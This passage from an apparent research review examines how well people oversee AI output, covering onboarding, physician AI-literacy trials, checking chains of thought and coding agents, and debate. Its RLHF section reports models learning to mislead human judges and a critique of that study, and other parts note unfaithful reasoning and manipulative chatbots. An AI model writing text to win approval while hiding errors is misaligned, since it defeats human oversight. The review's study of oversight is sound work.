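But they could have learned much more. The AI's errors depended entirely on the topic, and the lesson covered nine of the 11 topics, so someone who learned and applied it fully would have used the AI almost only when it was right. Half of the group wrote accurate rules, compared with 14 of the 50 people in the LIME group. Yet even those who wrote accurate rules let the AI answer almost half of the questions it got wrong. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people sometimes let the AI answer because pressing the button was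 less work than selecting an answer, but they also found that people often did not follow their own rules.

People who wrote accurate rules scored about nine points higher than those who did not. The rules may have helped them, or careful people may be better at both writing rules and answering questions.

### Teaching with written rules

Half of the people had failed to describe the regions correctly, so the next version of the training, presented in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), has a language model write the rules that describe them. After the model drafts a description of a region, the software searches for cases outside the region that fit the description and cases inside it that don't. The language model then revises the description to correct both kinds of error.

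This version also measures when people already rely on the AI instead of guessing. One group does the task alone, and another does it with the AI but without onboarding. Each region must contain neither too few nor too many cases, have one choice that is best for most of them, and bring at least a minimum gain. A region can also depend on the AI's answer, so a lender's rule might apply only when the model recommends refusing a loan.

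The researchers tested the rules on two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in noisy road images, and onboarding raised their accuracy by 5.2% compared with no onboarding. In the second, people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on many subjects, and onboarding had no effect. Showing people the recommendations during that task without onboarding them first made their performance worse. A recommendation to ignore the AI also comes from a machine, and people who have not learned where it comes from may have trouble judging it.

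All participants saw a card showing how well people and the AI performed, so learning the AI's overall accuracy does not by itself explain the gain on traffic lights. That gain is the best evidence in this group of studies that teaching people where a model fails can help. However, the accuracy figure alone does not show whether people got better at telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones or just relied on it more.

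Simpler onboarding may sometimes be enough. Mozannar and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which seven hand-picked examples helped online workers recognise when a model that answers questions about pictures would fail.

### Someone must already know where the model is wrong

All of these methods need a set of cases with known right answers. A lender can wait to see which loans default, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Courts likewise never learn what the defendants they jail would have done if released. The cases must also be separate from the model's training data, since a model usually does better on cases it has already seen and would look more reliable than it is.

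Knowing only where the AI fails is not enough either, because ignoring it doesn't help where people would do even worse. In the 2021 simulations, learners who received no lesson were 16.7 points short of the best possible accuracy. The lesson reduced that gap to 13.5 points when the software had no information about where learners made mistakes, and to 6.4 when it did, so most of the benefit depended on that information.

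The model's mistakes must also form recognisable groups, because people can't learn a rule from mistakes that have nothing in common. Mozannar and colleagues first considered using one of the best models available in 2021 for the Wikipedia questions, but a detailed analysis found only a few small regions where it was often wrong. They created the simulated AI partly for this reason. Its good and bad topics were neatly divided, which made the lesson much easier than it would have been for the real model. A minimum region size will also exclude rare faults, even serious ones.

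An organisation that knows where its model fails could repair the model or automatically send those cases to a person. Mozannar and colleagues give several reasons for training people anyway. The law may require a human to make the final decision. A doctor may know something about a patient that the software does not, or may be unusually tired or busy that day. People who make the final decision can also adapt when conditions change and may notice errors that the test cases did not contain. To notice those errors, they have to keep checking the model where the lesson told them to trust it. The spacecraft students' results suggest that people may not keep checking, because students who had learned to watch for missed alarms still followed wrong diagnoses.

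## Physicians and lay users given courses in AI literacy

AI literacy training teaches how AI fails in general, so unlike onboarding, it does not require anyone to find out where a particular model fails. A hospital can teach one course to all its doctors, whatever software they use, and hope that it helps them catch errors nobody has catalogued yet.

### ChatGPT's advice with planted errors

Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested 44 physicians registered in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. It covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers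 had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. The results appeared in NEJM AI in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers meant trained doctors to be able to identify the errors. An earlier registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), explains the scoring. Physicians earned points for naming three plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top diagnosis and for sensible next steps. The graders did not know which group each physician was in.

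| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the second group must have scored about 62% on both measures in the three cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. The errors could not have misled the rest, so the drop was probably steeper among those who did consult it.

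Every physician in the trial had taken the training, so the result shows at most that 20 hours of training did not remove automation bias. It does not show whether the training had any effect, because untrained physicians might have lost more than 14 points, fewer, or the same number. The course's instruction on prompting was also irrelevant to the test, because the recommendations were already written.

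Even the narrower conclusion needs a qualification, because no group worked without AI. Physicians with unaltered advice had six mostly good answers to draw on, while the others had three. Someone who spotted and ignored all three errors would still have lacked correct advice on those cases. The 14 points therefore combine the harm of being misled with the harm of lacking good advice.

### Trained physicians with and without a model

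An earlier trial by the same group suggests that physicians could do much worse without good advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 physicians in Pakistan who had all received AI training. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4% per case, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

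If the vignettes in the two trials were equally hard, physicians who rejected every flawed recommendation and worked alone would have scored about 43% on those cases, well below the 62% that the group in the later trial seems to have scored. This doesn't show that the flawed advice was harmless, because the vignettes may have differed and a recommendation with a planted error can still list useful findings and next steps. But it leaves open how much of the loss was due to automation bias, which only a group without AI could have shown.

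The language model alone outscored the physicians who used it by 11.5 points, which puts it at about 83%. These physicians would have done better, on average, by copying its answers. Their large gain is good evidence that a model can help trained physicians, but weak evidence of whether they could tell when the model was wrong.

The training may explain the gain, but the evidence does not establish it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) suggests that AI support may bring larger benefits when it comes with AI literacy training, and an American trial seems consistent with that. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave half of 50 US physicians access to a language model, without the long course that the Pakistani physicians took. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical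 Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it. The Americans gained about an eighth of what they could have gained by copying the model, compared with about seven-tenths for the Pakistani physicians.

But the Pakistani physicians started more than 30 points lower, so they had far more to gain and more reason to take advice. With the model, they still scored slightly lower than the Americans. The trials also took place in different countries at different times, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the course. If the course made physicians more willing to adopt the model's answers, it would have helped when the advice was good and hurt when it contained errors. The consultants who received a short overview of GPT-4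 showed a similar pattern, though the extra harm in their case could have been due to chance.

### Medical students and experienced radiologists

A teaching exercise in the United States also lacked an untrained comparison group, so it cannot show what the training contributed. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26, about one in seven, even though they had just heard about AI's limits.

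Hayden and colleagues also conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, because both those who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. This inference is weak, since a student who switched to a worse answer because of the chatbot is right to call it influential. To test whether students could tell the difference, the researchers would have had to ask them whether the influence was good or bad.

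Somewhat better evidence suggests that medical experience protects people against wrong suggestions. In the mammography experiment on automation bias that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. All three experience groups were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced readers were right 19.8% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only 45.5% of the time. Researchers cannot assign experience at random, and experienced readers may differ in other ways. Still, a reader who can judge the scan independently can compare that judgment with the suggestion, and a course on language models does not teach people to read scans.

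### A traffic light beside the advice

In its third trial, the Lahore group kept the same training but changed the display. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors for every physician. Half the physicians saw only the advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a percentage rating with a red, orange or green light.

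According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three language models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy was 90% and the three models gave ratings of 95%, 90% and 70%, the average would be 85% and the physician would see a red light.

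Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The two signals probably influenced physicians in different ways. The light varied from case to case, so it could help them identify which recommendations to doubt, whereas the accuracy figure was the same for every vignette and could only make them more or less wary in general. No group saw only one of the signals, so the trial does not show how much each contributed.

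A higher score also does not mean that the physicians became better judges of AI advice. A physician could accept the recommendations with a green light and rework those with a red one without examining ChatGPT's reasoning. That physician would be relying on the three models to detect errors, but would still have to make the diagnosis, because a red light does not show what is wrong with the patient. Any improvement on the flawed cases must therefore have come partly from the physicians' own medical knowledge or from the conventional resources they could also consult.

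Two changes to the experiment would help to distinguish better judgment from obedience to the lights. The researchers could show some misleading lights, such as a green one beside an error, and see whether physicians still caught the error. They could also remove the lights for the last few vignettes and see whether the benefit lasted. The main result is an average score across all six vignettes, so it cannot be used to settle either question.

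The light may also have been more reliable in this trial than it would be in a hospital. It relied on three models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which was also the model ChatGPT was using. GPT-5.1 may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted into its answer. It is less likely to detect its own mistakes, and the other two models may miss some of the same ones. If all three are confidently wrong, the physician sees a green light beside bad advice and has more reason to accept it than without the light. The interface kept its standard safety warnings beside green lights for this reason, but the physicians in the earlier trial had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the advice was wrong.

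### Lessons that researchers assigned at random

None of the three Lahore trials varied the training, so they cannot show its effect. Researchers have varied it in experiments with lay people. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied how brief lessons on machine learning affect how much people rely on a model for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data.

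Models tend to be less reliable on cases unlike their training data. A short course can teach this, which could help people decide which outputs to doubt. But they would still need some knowledge of the task to recognise such cases and find a better answer.

### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether a lesson on language models makes people harder for chatbots to persuade. The lesson is a game of about 15 minutes in which players act as a language model in training. They first pick the most likely next word in a text, then imitate example answers, and finally choose whichever of two answers a scoring system rates higher. A falling or rising score shows how well they are doing. Players also see manipulative messages, help produce a persuasive message about losing weight, and learn how models use emotional appeals.

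The researchers randomly assigned US adults to play the game or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI, and analysed results from 274 of them. Each person then chatted with one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, the second tried to get money for no stated purpose, and the third recommended hotels and promoted some as "Featured". Participants knew that no real money was involved.

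People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded across the three situations (95% interval 1% to 66%). In the video group, 32.4% paid the chatbot that had no good reason to ask. A 42% reduction in the odds would lower that to about 22%.

The overall result suggests that players mostly became harder to persuade rather than better at telling honest persuasion from manipulation, the skill that matters most for oversight. Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the appeal for a real charity, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like general resistance. Each combination of lesson and chatbot had only about 46 people, so the experiment could have missed a real difference between the situations.

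The researchers see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave the charity more on average than the video group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and gave the manipulative chatbot less ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the game affected who refused, so the remaining groups are not comparable. Players also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, which the researchers count as a good sign because they had classed that situation as ethical. Yet when they analyzed the conversations, they found that biased information was the hotel chatbot's most common tactic, so it is not obvious that a well-taught person should have found it more truthful.

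How the game worked is also unclear. Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did, at 55.2 points out of 70 against 51.4. But people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade, and the ratings did not account for the game's effect. Trust in AI did not account for it either, since it fell by similar amounts in both groups. The lessons on manipulation may have produced most of the effect, or players may have paid more attention to the game than the other group paid to the video. An employer who judges a course by the AI literacy its staff report afterwards would be relying on a measure that did not predict behaviour here.

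### Explanations and a lesson in the same experiment

Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, varied both explanations and teaching. In an online game, 410 people went on a virtual mushroom hunt and tried to pick only edible ones, with help from an app that identified mushrooms from pictures. Some participants also saw explanations, which combined feature attributions with example images. Separately, some received a lesson on how the AI worked. The experiment thus had four groups:

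| | No lesson | Lesson on how the AI worked |
|---|---|---|
| **App's answer only** | Neither | Lesson alone |
| **App's answer and explanations** | Explanations alone | Both |

Few studies in the field use this design. It lets researchers measure the effects of explanations alone and teaching alone, and test whether the two work better together.

People who saw explanations made better decisions than those who did not, and their trust in the app was closer to what was warranted. Neither the lesson nor participants' existing knowledge of AI or mushrooms had a detectable effect on performance. In a follow-up, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (2022), 328 visitors to an Austrian art festival played a similar game on tablets while walking through an artificial forest. Explanations again improved their decisions but this time did not change their trust.

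These explanations may have been useful because of the example images. A person doesn't need to know how the app works to compare the mushroom in front of them with pictures of the species it named. Clinicians also did better when they saw similar past cases instead of a heat map. But participants in the mushroom experiments saw attributions and examples together, so those experiments cannot confirm that the examples made the difference.

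The finding about mushroom knowledge is harder to reconcile with the other evidence, because experience seemed to protect the radiologists somewhat against wrong suggestions. Perhaps few players knew enough about mushrooms for their knowledge to matter, or the explanations and the app supplied most of what an amateur would know.

The lack of a detectable effect is some evidence that the lesson didn't help, but it isn't conclusive. With about 205 people in each half of the sample, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.28 standard deviations or more, which is fairly small. If the lesson helped only the people who saw explanations, the benefit would have had to be about 0.55 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. The lesson covered how the AI worked. A lesson on how to compare a mushroom with the example images, or on which poisonous species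 the app tends to mistake for edible ones, might have helped more.

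## People checking a model's written reasoning and work

A chain of thought gives an overseer more to check than an answer alone, because a bad step may be visible even when the conclusion sounds right. Researchers have mostly tested readers with no training in checking such reasoning, so the results mainly show where training might help.

### Radiologists shown GPT-4's reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a medical journal's picture quiz, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. Twenty-four radiologists worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds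 of advice from GPT-4, with its mistakes left in.

| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over working without AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with brief reasons | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with a chain of thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

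The last column covers cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong. The gain from the chain of thought was clearly statistically significant (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2 points), but the chain of thought's 7.2-point advantage over the single diagnosis was barely significant (0.3 to 14.2).

The last column of the table gives little support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct GPT-4's errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time whether or not they saw a chain of thought. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both right, they followed 90.8% of diagnoses with a chain of thought and 90.1% without one. Those figures give a d′ of about 1.8 in both groups.

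The two groups did differ when GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought gave that diagnosis 94.0% of the time, compared with 81.2% for those who saw the brief version. This raised their accuracy, but one would not expect it if they were checking the reasoning for errors. Each group saw only a few such cases, and some radiologists may have reached the same diagnosis as GPT-4 independently.

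More accurate advice probably accounts for part of the gain. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out a chain of thought and 15 when it did not. That one extra correct case would add 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point gain, if radiologists followed correct advice 90% of the time and would otherwise have missed the diagnosis.

The researchers tried to allow for this in two ways. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with the brief version. But when they kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong, the chain of thought made no significant difference. The reported percentages imply that only eight cases remained, and accuracy on them was already about 90% with the brief advice, so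 this comparison could easily have missed a real benefit.

The list of five diagnoses was more clearly harmful. Radiologists followed its wrong first choice 80% of the time when the explanation was also wrong and 63% of the time when it was not. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages physicians from considering other diagnoses. In smaller studies, clinicians did better with displays that set out evidence for and against a diagnosis, which the list does not do.

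GPT-4 by itself outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who read its reasoning.

### Citations that seem to support an answer

When a model cites sources, physicians can check its answer against something other than the model's text. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, an assistant that searches clinical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

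The citations affected how physicians treated both right and wrong answers. The table covers questions that only the physician or only CORA got right at first.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician corrected a wrong answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician gave up a right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

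When physicians thought a citation supported CORA's answer, they switched to wrong answers almost as readily as to right ones (d′ of about 0.3). When they saw no such support, they distinguished better between right and wrong answers (d′ of about 1.0) and were much less likely to switch.

Checking citations still gave physicians some evidence about whether an answer was right. In these disagreements, they found support for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. A citation that seems relevant is a reason to take an answer more seriously, but these physicians treated it as nearly decisive. A lesson could warn them that a relevant source may not settle the question.

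The pattern does not prove that citations caused the mistakes. Physicians who had already come to agree with CORA's answer may have read its sources generously, and no group saw the answers without citations. The numbers in the bottom row are also small. As with the radiologists, the physicians would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the reported figures imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time.

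### Reasoning as a record of what the model did

An overseer can check a chain of thought for mistakes, as a teacher checks a pupil's working, even if the text is not faithful. But to find out whether the model used a shortcut, the overseer needs faithful text and must be able to work out from it what influenced the model's answer.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) found that lay readers were very poor at identifying which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one. The researchers took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written while solving easy school mathematics problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the next sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted one had influenced the original. Participants saw a sentence and four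 earlier ones, and had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would have changed the later one. They also saw how the replacement began, as a hint.

The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 29.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Those with a scientific background, more education or more AI experience did no better, and neither did those who spent longer on a question. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only 40% of the time, so people largely shared the same misconceptions.

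One question shows why the task was so hard. The problem asked how far a man runs in a week, and the question was about a sentence that stated the length of each sprint. The correct choice was a filler sentence in which the model proposed to take things step by step. An earlier sentence that gave the sprint length was an obvious choice, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the length in the problem.

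The result therefore provides little evidence about whether people can spot a mistake in arithmetic. The test also did not measure effects on final answers, which can stay the same even when the next sentence changes. The result does show that people cannot tell which sentences influenced a model by reading them as they would read a person's account. Scores also varied by model, from 20.9% for Qwen-3 to 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1, so a lesson based on one model might not apply to another.

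A model can reach a right answer through invalid reasoning. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained very small language models on artificial mathematics problems in which software can check every step. Right answers nearly always came with valid reasoning on problems like those in training, but 31.6% of right answers on the hardest problems did not. More than half of these invalid chains of reasoning had correct grammar and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, so a reader who only rechecked the arithmetic would have missed the error.

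In another test, the researchers trained models on reasoning copied from unrelated problems. These models never wrote a valid chain of reasoning, but they still correctly answered about 82% of problems of familiar difficulty, mostly the shorter ones. Puduppully and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, and they point out that a model may compute something useful internally while writing nonsense. Large commercial models may also behave differently. Still, the findings suggest that readers can't assume an answer is wrong because the reasoning is flawed, as the radiologists' cases also showed, or that the reasoning is valid because the answer is right.

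### Errors planted in the reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which flaws readers notice by planting errors in a model's reasoning about everyday moral questions. Each of 800 online workers saw one case, with a picture, a description of what someone did, the model's verdict on whether it was acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The reasoning contained either no planted errors or one kind of error. Workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar cases.

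| Reasoning | Workers who reported an error | d′ | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The d′ values, calculated from the second column, compare each kind of error with clean reasoning. People were reasonably good at noticing contradictions and invented details, which they could point to on the page or check against the picture. They were worst at finding missing steps, overlooking about 60% of them. Some may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, which is sometimes a fair judgment. Missing steps were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined untampered reasoning from six models.

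People who agreed more with the verdict reported fewer errors (a correlation of −0.29). In cases with a planted error, those who missed it rated their agreement with the verdict 4.08 on average, compared with 3.30 for those who noticed it. Agreement may have made people less inclined to look for faults, or spotting a contradiction may have given them good reason to agree less, since workers answered the question about errors before they rated their agreement. Park and colleagues therefore do not claim that agreement reduced attention. A firmer test would record people's own verdicts first, then compare how often they catch the same error in reasoning that reaches their conclusion and in reasoning that reaches the opposite one.

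The researchers also gave the task to AI models, which had the same trouble with missing steps. For the models, the instructions mattered a lot. When asked generally to look for errors, a model caught 31% of missing steps and wrongly flagged 20% of clean chains. When the instructions described the types of error, it caught 79% with no increase in false alarms. Instructions focused on missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the model then flagged half of the clean chains.

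A lesson for people might work similarly. Teaching them the main types of error could help them tell correct work from flawed work, while drilling them on a single type could lead them to see it where it isn't present. Park and colleagues did not test such instructions on their human participants, so this is conjecture.

Readers' preferences are a poor guide to how a model's reasoning should be laid out. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared several layouts, and participants most often saw nonexistent mistakes in the layout they most often chose as best for catching mistakes. The plainest layout, an ordinary chain of thought, gave the best overall results. An organisation that picked a layout by asking its reviewers might choose one that wastes their time.

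Length is another obstacle. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who described long chains as repetitive and hard to trace from premise to conclusion, especially where the model had backtracked. To check a step, some searched the web or compared it with what they already knew. Their difficulty was partly a lack of independent information, which skill at reading the chain would not supply.

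### Checking a coding agent's work

An AI agent produces work as well as text about it, and the overseer can test that work directly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail for another, and had a silent defect that passed the tests for the remaining one. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

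They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Their confidence hardly varied with success. In the first round, they rated their confidence at an average of 4.30 out of 5 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks with a missed defect, so relying on reviewers to say when they were unsure would have revealed few of these failures.

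People seldom failed because they hadn't checked at all. The researchers tracked how far people got in each task, and the table gives the share that reached each stage.

| Stage | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
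| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed it, by any route | 27.8% | 51.4% |

In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing cancelled charges would not. To think of the refund test, a person has to ask what could go wrong in this particular program. However, in five tasks people produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

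Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, a significant difference after adjusting for task difficulty. Participants did not check more often in the second round, but they recognised what was wrong more often. General suspicion cannot explain the improvement, since a person must locate a defect to fix it.

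This is encouraging evidence that feedback on missed errors can improve oversight, but it isn't proof, because everyone received the feedback and practising with the agent on three tasks could have produced the same improvement. Dissanayake and colleagues also do not report how often people broke correct code. Confidence barely changed after the feedback, averaging 4.17 on silent-defect tasks in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

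A visible failure may also have made people more attentive, though briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the difference could be smaller in a larger study. The students in the spacecraft experiments also checked more after an early failure.

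Knowledge of programming mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom used them. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the result is consistent with the finding that experience gave radiologists and dermatologists some protection against wrong advice.

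Professional developers are also tempted to stop at the supplied tests. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at one large technology company. These users aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, as the cost-benefit account from the maze experiments would predict, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. They also did some oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could do and settling on a plan with it. This can prevent errors that reviewers would struggle to find later.

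### Text trained to win approval

All these readers faced errors that models had made by accident or that researchers had inserted. Training a model can also lead it to write what its readers accept. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. If raters cannot recognise certain errors, this process may reward answers that only look right.

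In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge outputs that small models produced before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers about long passages, with three minutes for each answer, and ten students with Python experience judged programs, with ten minutes for each. The training signals imitated human judgment in different ways.

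| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After | Judges' overall error rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models themselves hardly became more accurate. In the first row, judges ended up wrong more than half the time. They used their full three minutes on passages and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the untrained one, so they had not become lazier.

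Later work has cast serious doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims, but they did not rerun the others.

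The bugs affected how the models learned to write as they did, but capable people who tried at least as hard as before still accepted more wrong outputs from the altered models. The general worry also remains, because rewarding a model for approval also rewards any error its raters overlook. But the percentages in the table should no longer be used to estimate the effects of standard RLHF.

Training a model can make its text harder to check, but it might also make it easier. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded an OpenAI model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

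The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, to stand in for a human reader with limited ability. They trained it to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and they rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the verifier rated convincing. In a separate role, the larger model also wrote wrong solutions to test the verifier, and the researchers retrained the verifier on a mixture that included them. They wanted the verifier to accept the correct solutions and reject every incorrect one that a model of the same kind could produce.

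Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions from the helpful role, though no people took part in the training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. They were less often correct than those of the model trained for accuracy alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". People also found the deliberately wrong solutions harder to catch in later rounds, but this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

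This approach makes the model's written solutions easier to read, so an organisation would not have to teach every overseer to cope with impenetrable reasoning. Like onboarding, though, it requires problems with known answers. A legible solution may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer, so the approach could help people catch a faulty proof without revealing a hidden shortcut.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid the loss of accuracy by training two models. The solver learns only to find correct solutions, and the translator learns to turn each solution into a form that a weaker verifier can check. The paper proves that, at the equilibrium of this training game, the translations are checkable and faithful to the solver's solutions. The proof treats the verifier as a mathematical player, so it does not establish that a person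 with 45 seconds would judge the translations correctly.

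## Non-experts judging a stronger model through questioning and debate

A reader who doubts a step in a chain of thought can only reread it or check other sources. Consultancy lets the overseer, called the judge, question the model, and debate lets the judge hear a second model argue against it.

In consultancy, one model argues for an answer that the experimenters assign, which is wrong half the time. The judge can usually question the model. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for, which is closer to how people use chatbots. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them. Proponents of debate hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who couldn't find the truth alone can recognise it once an opponent has pointed out the flaws in the false argument.

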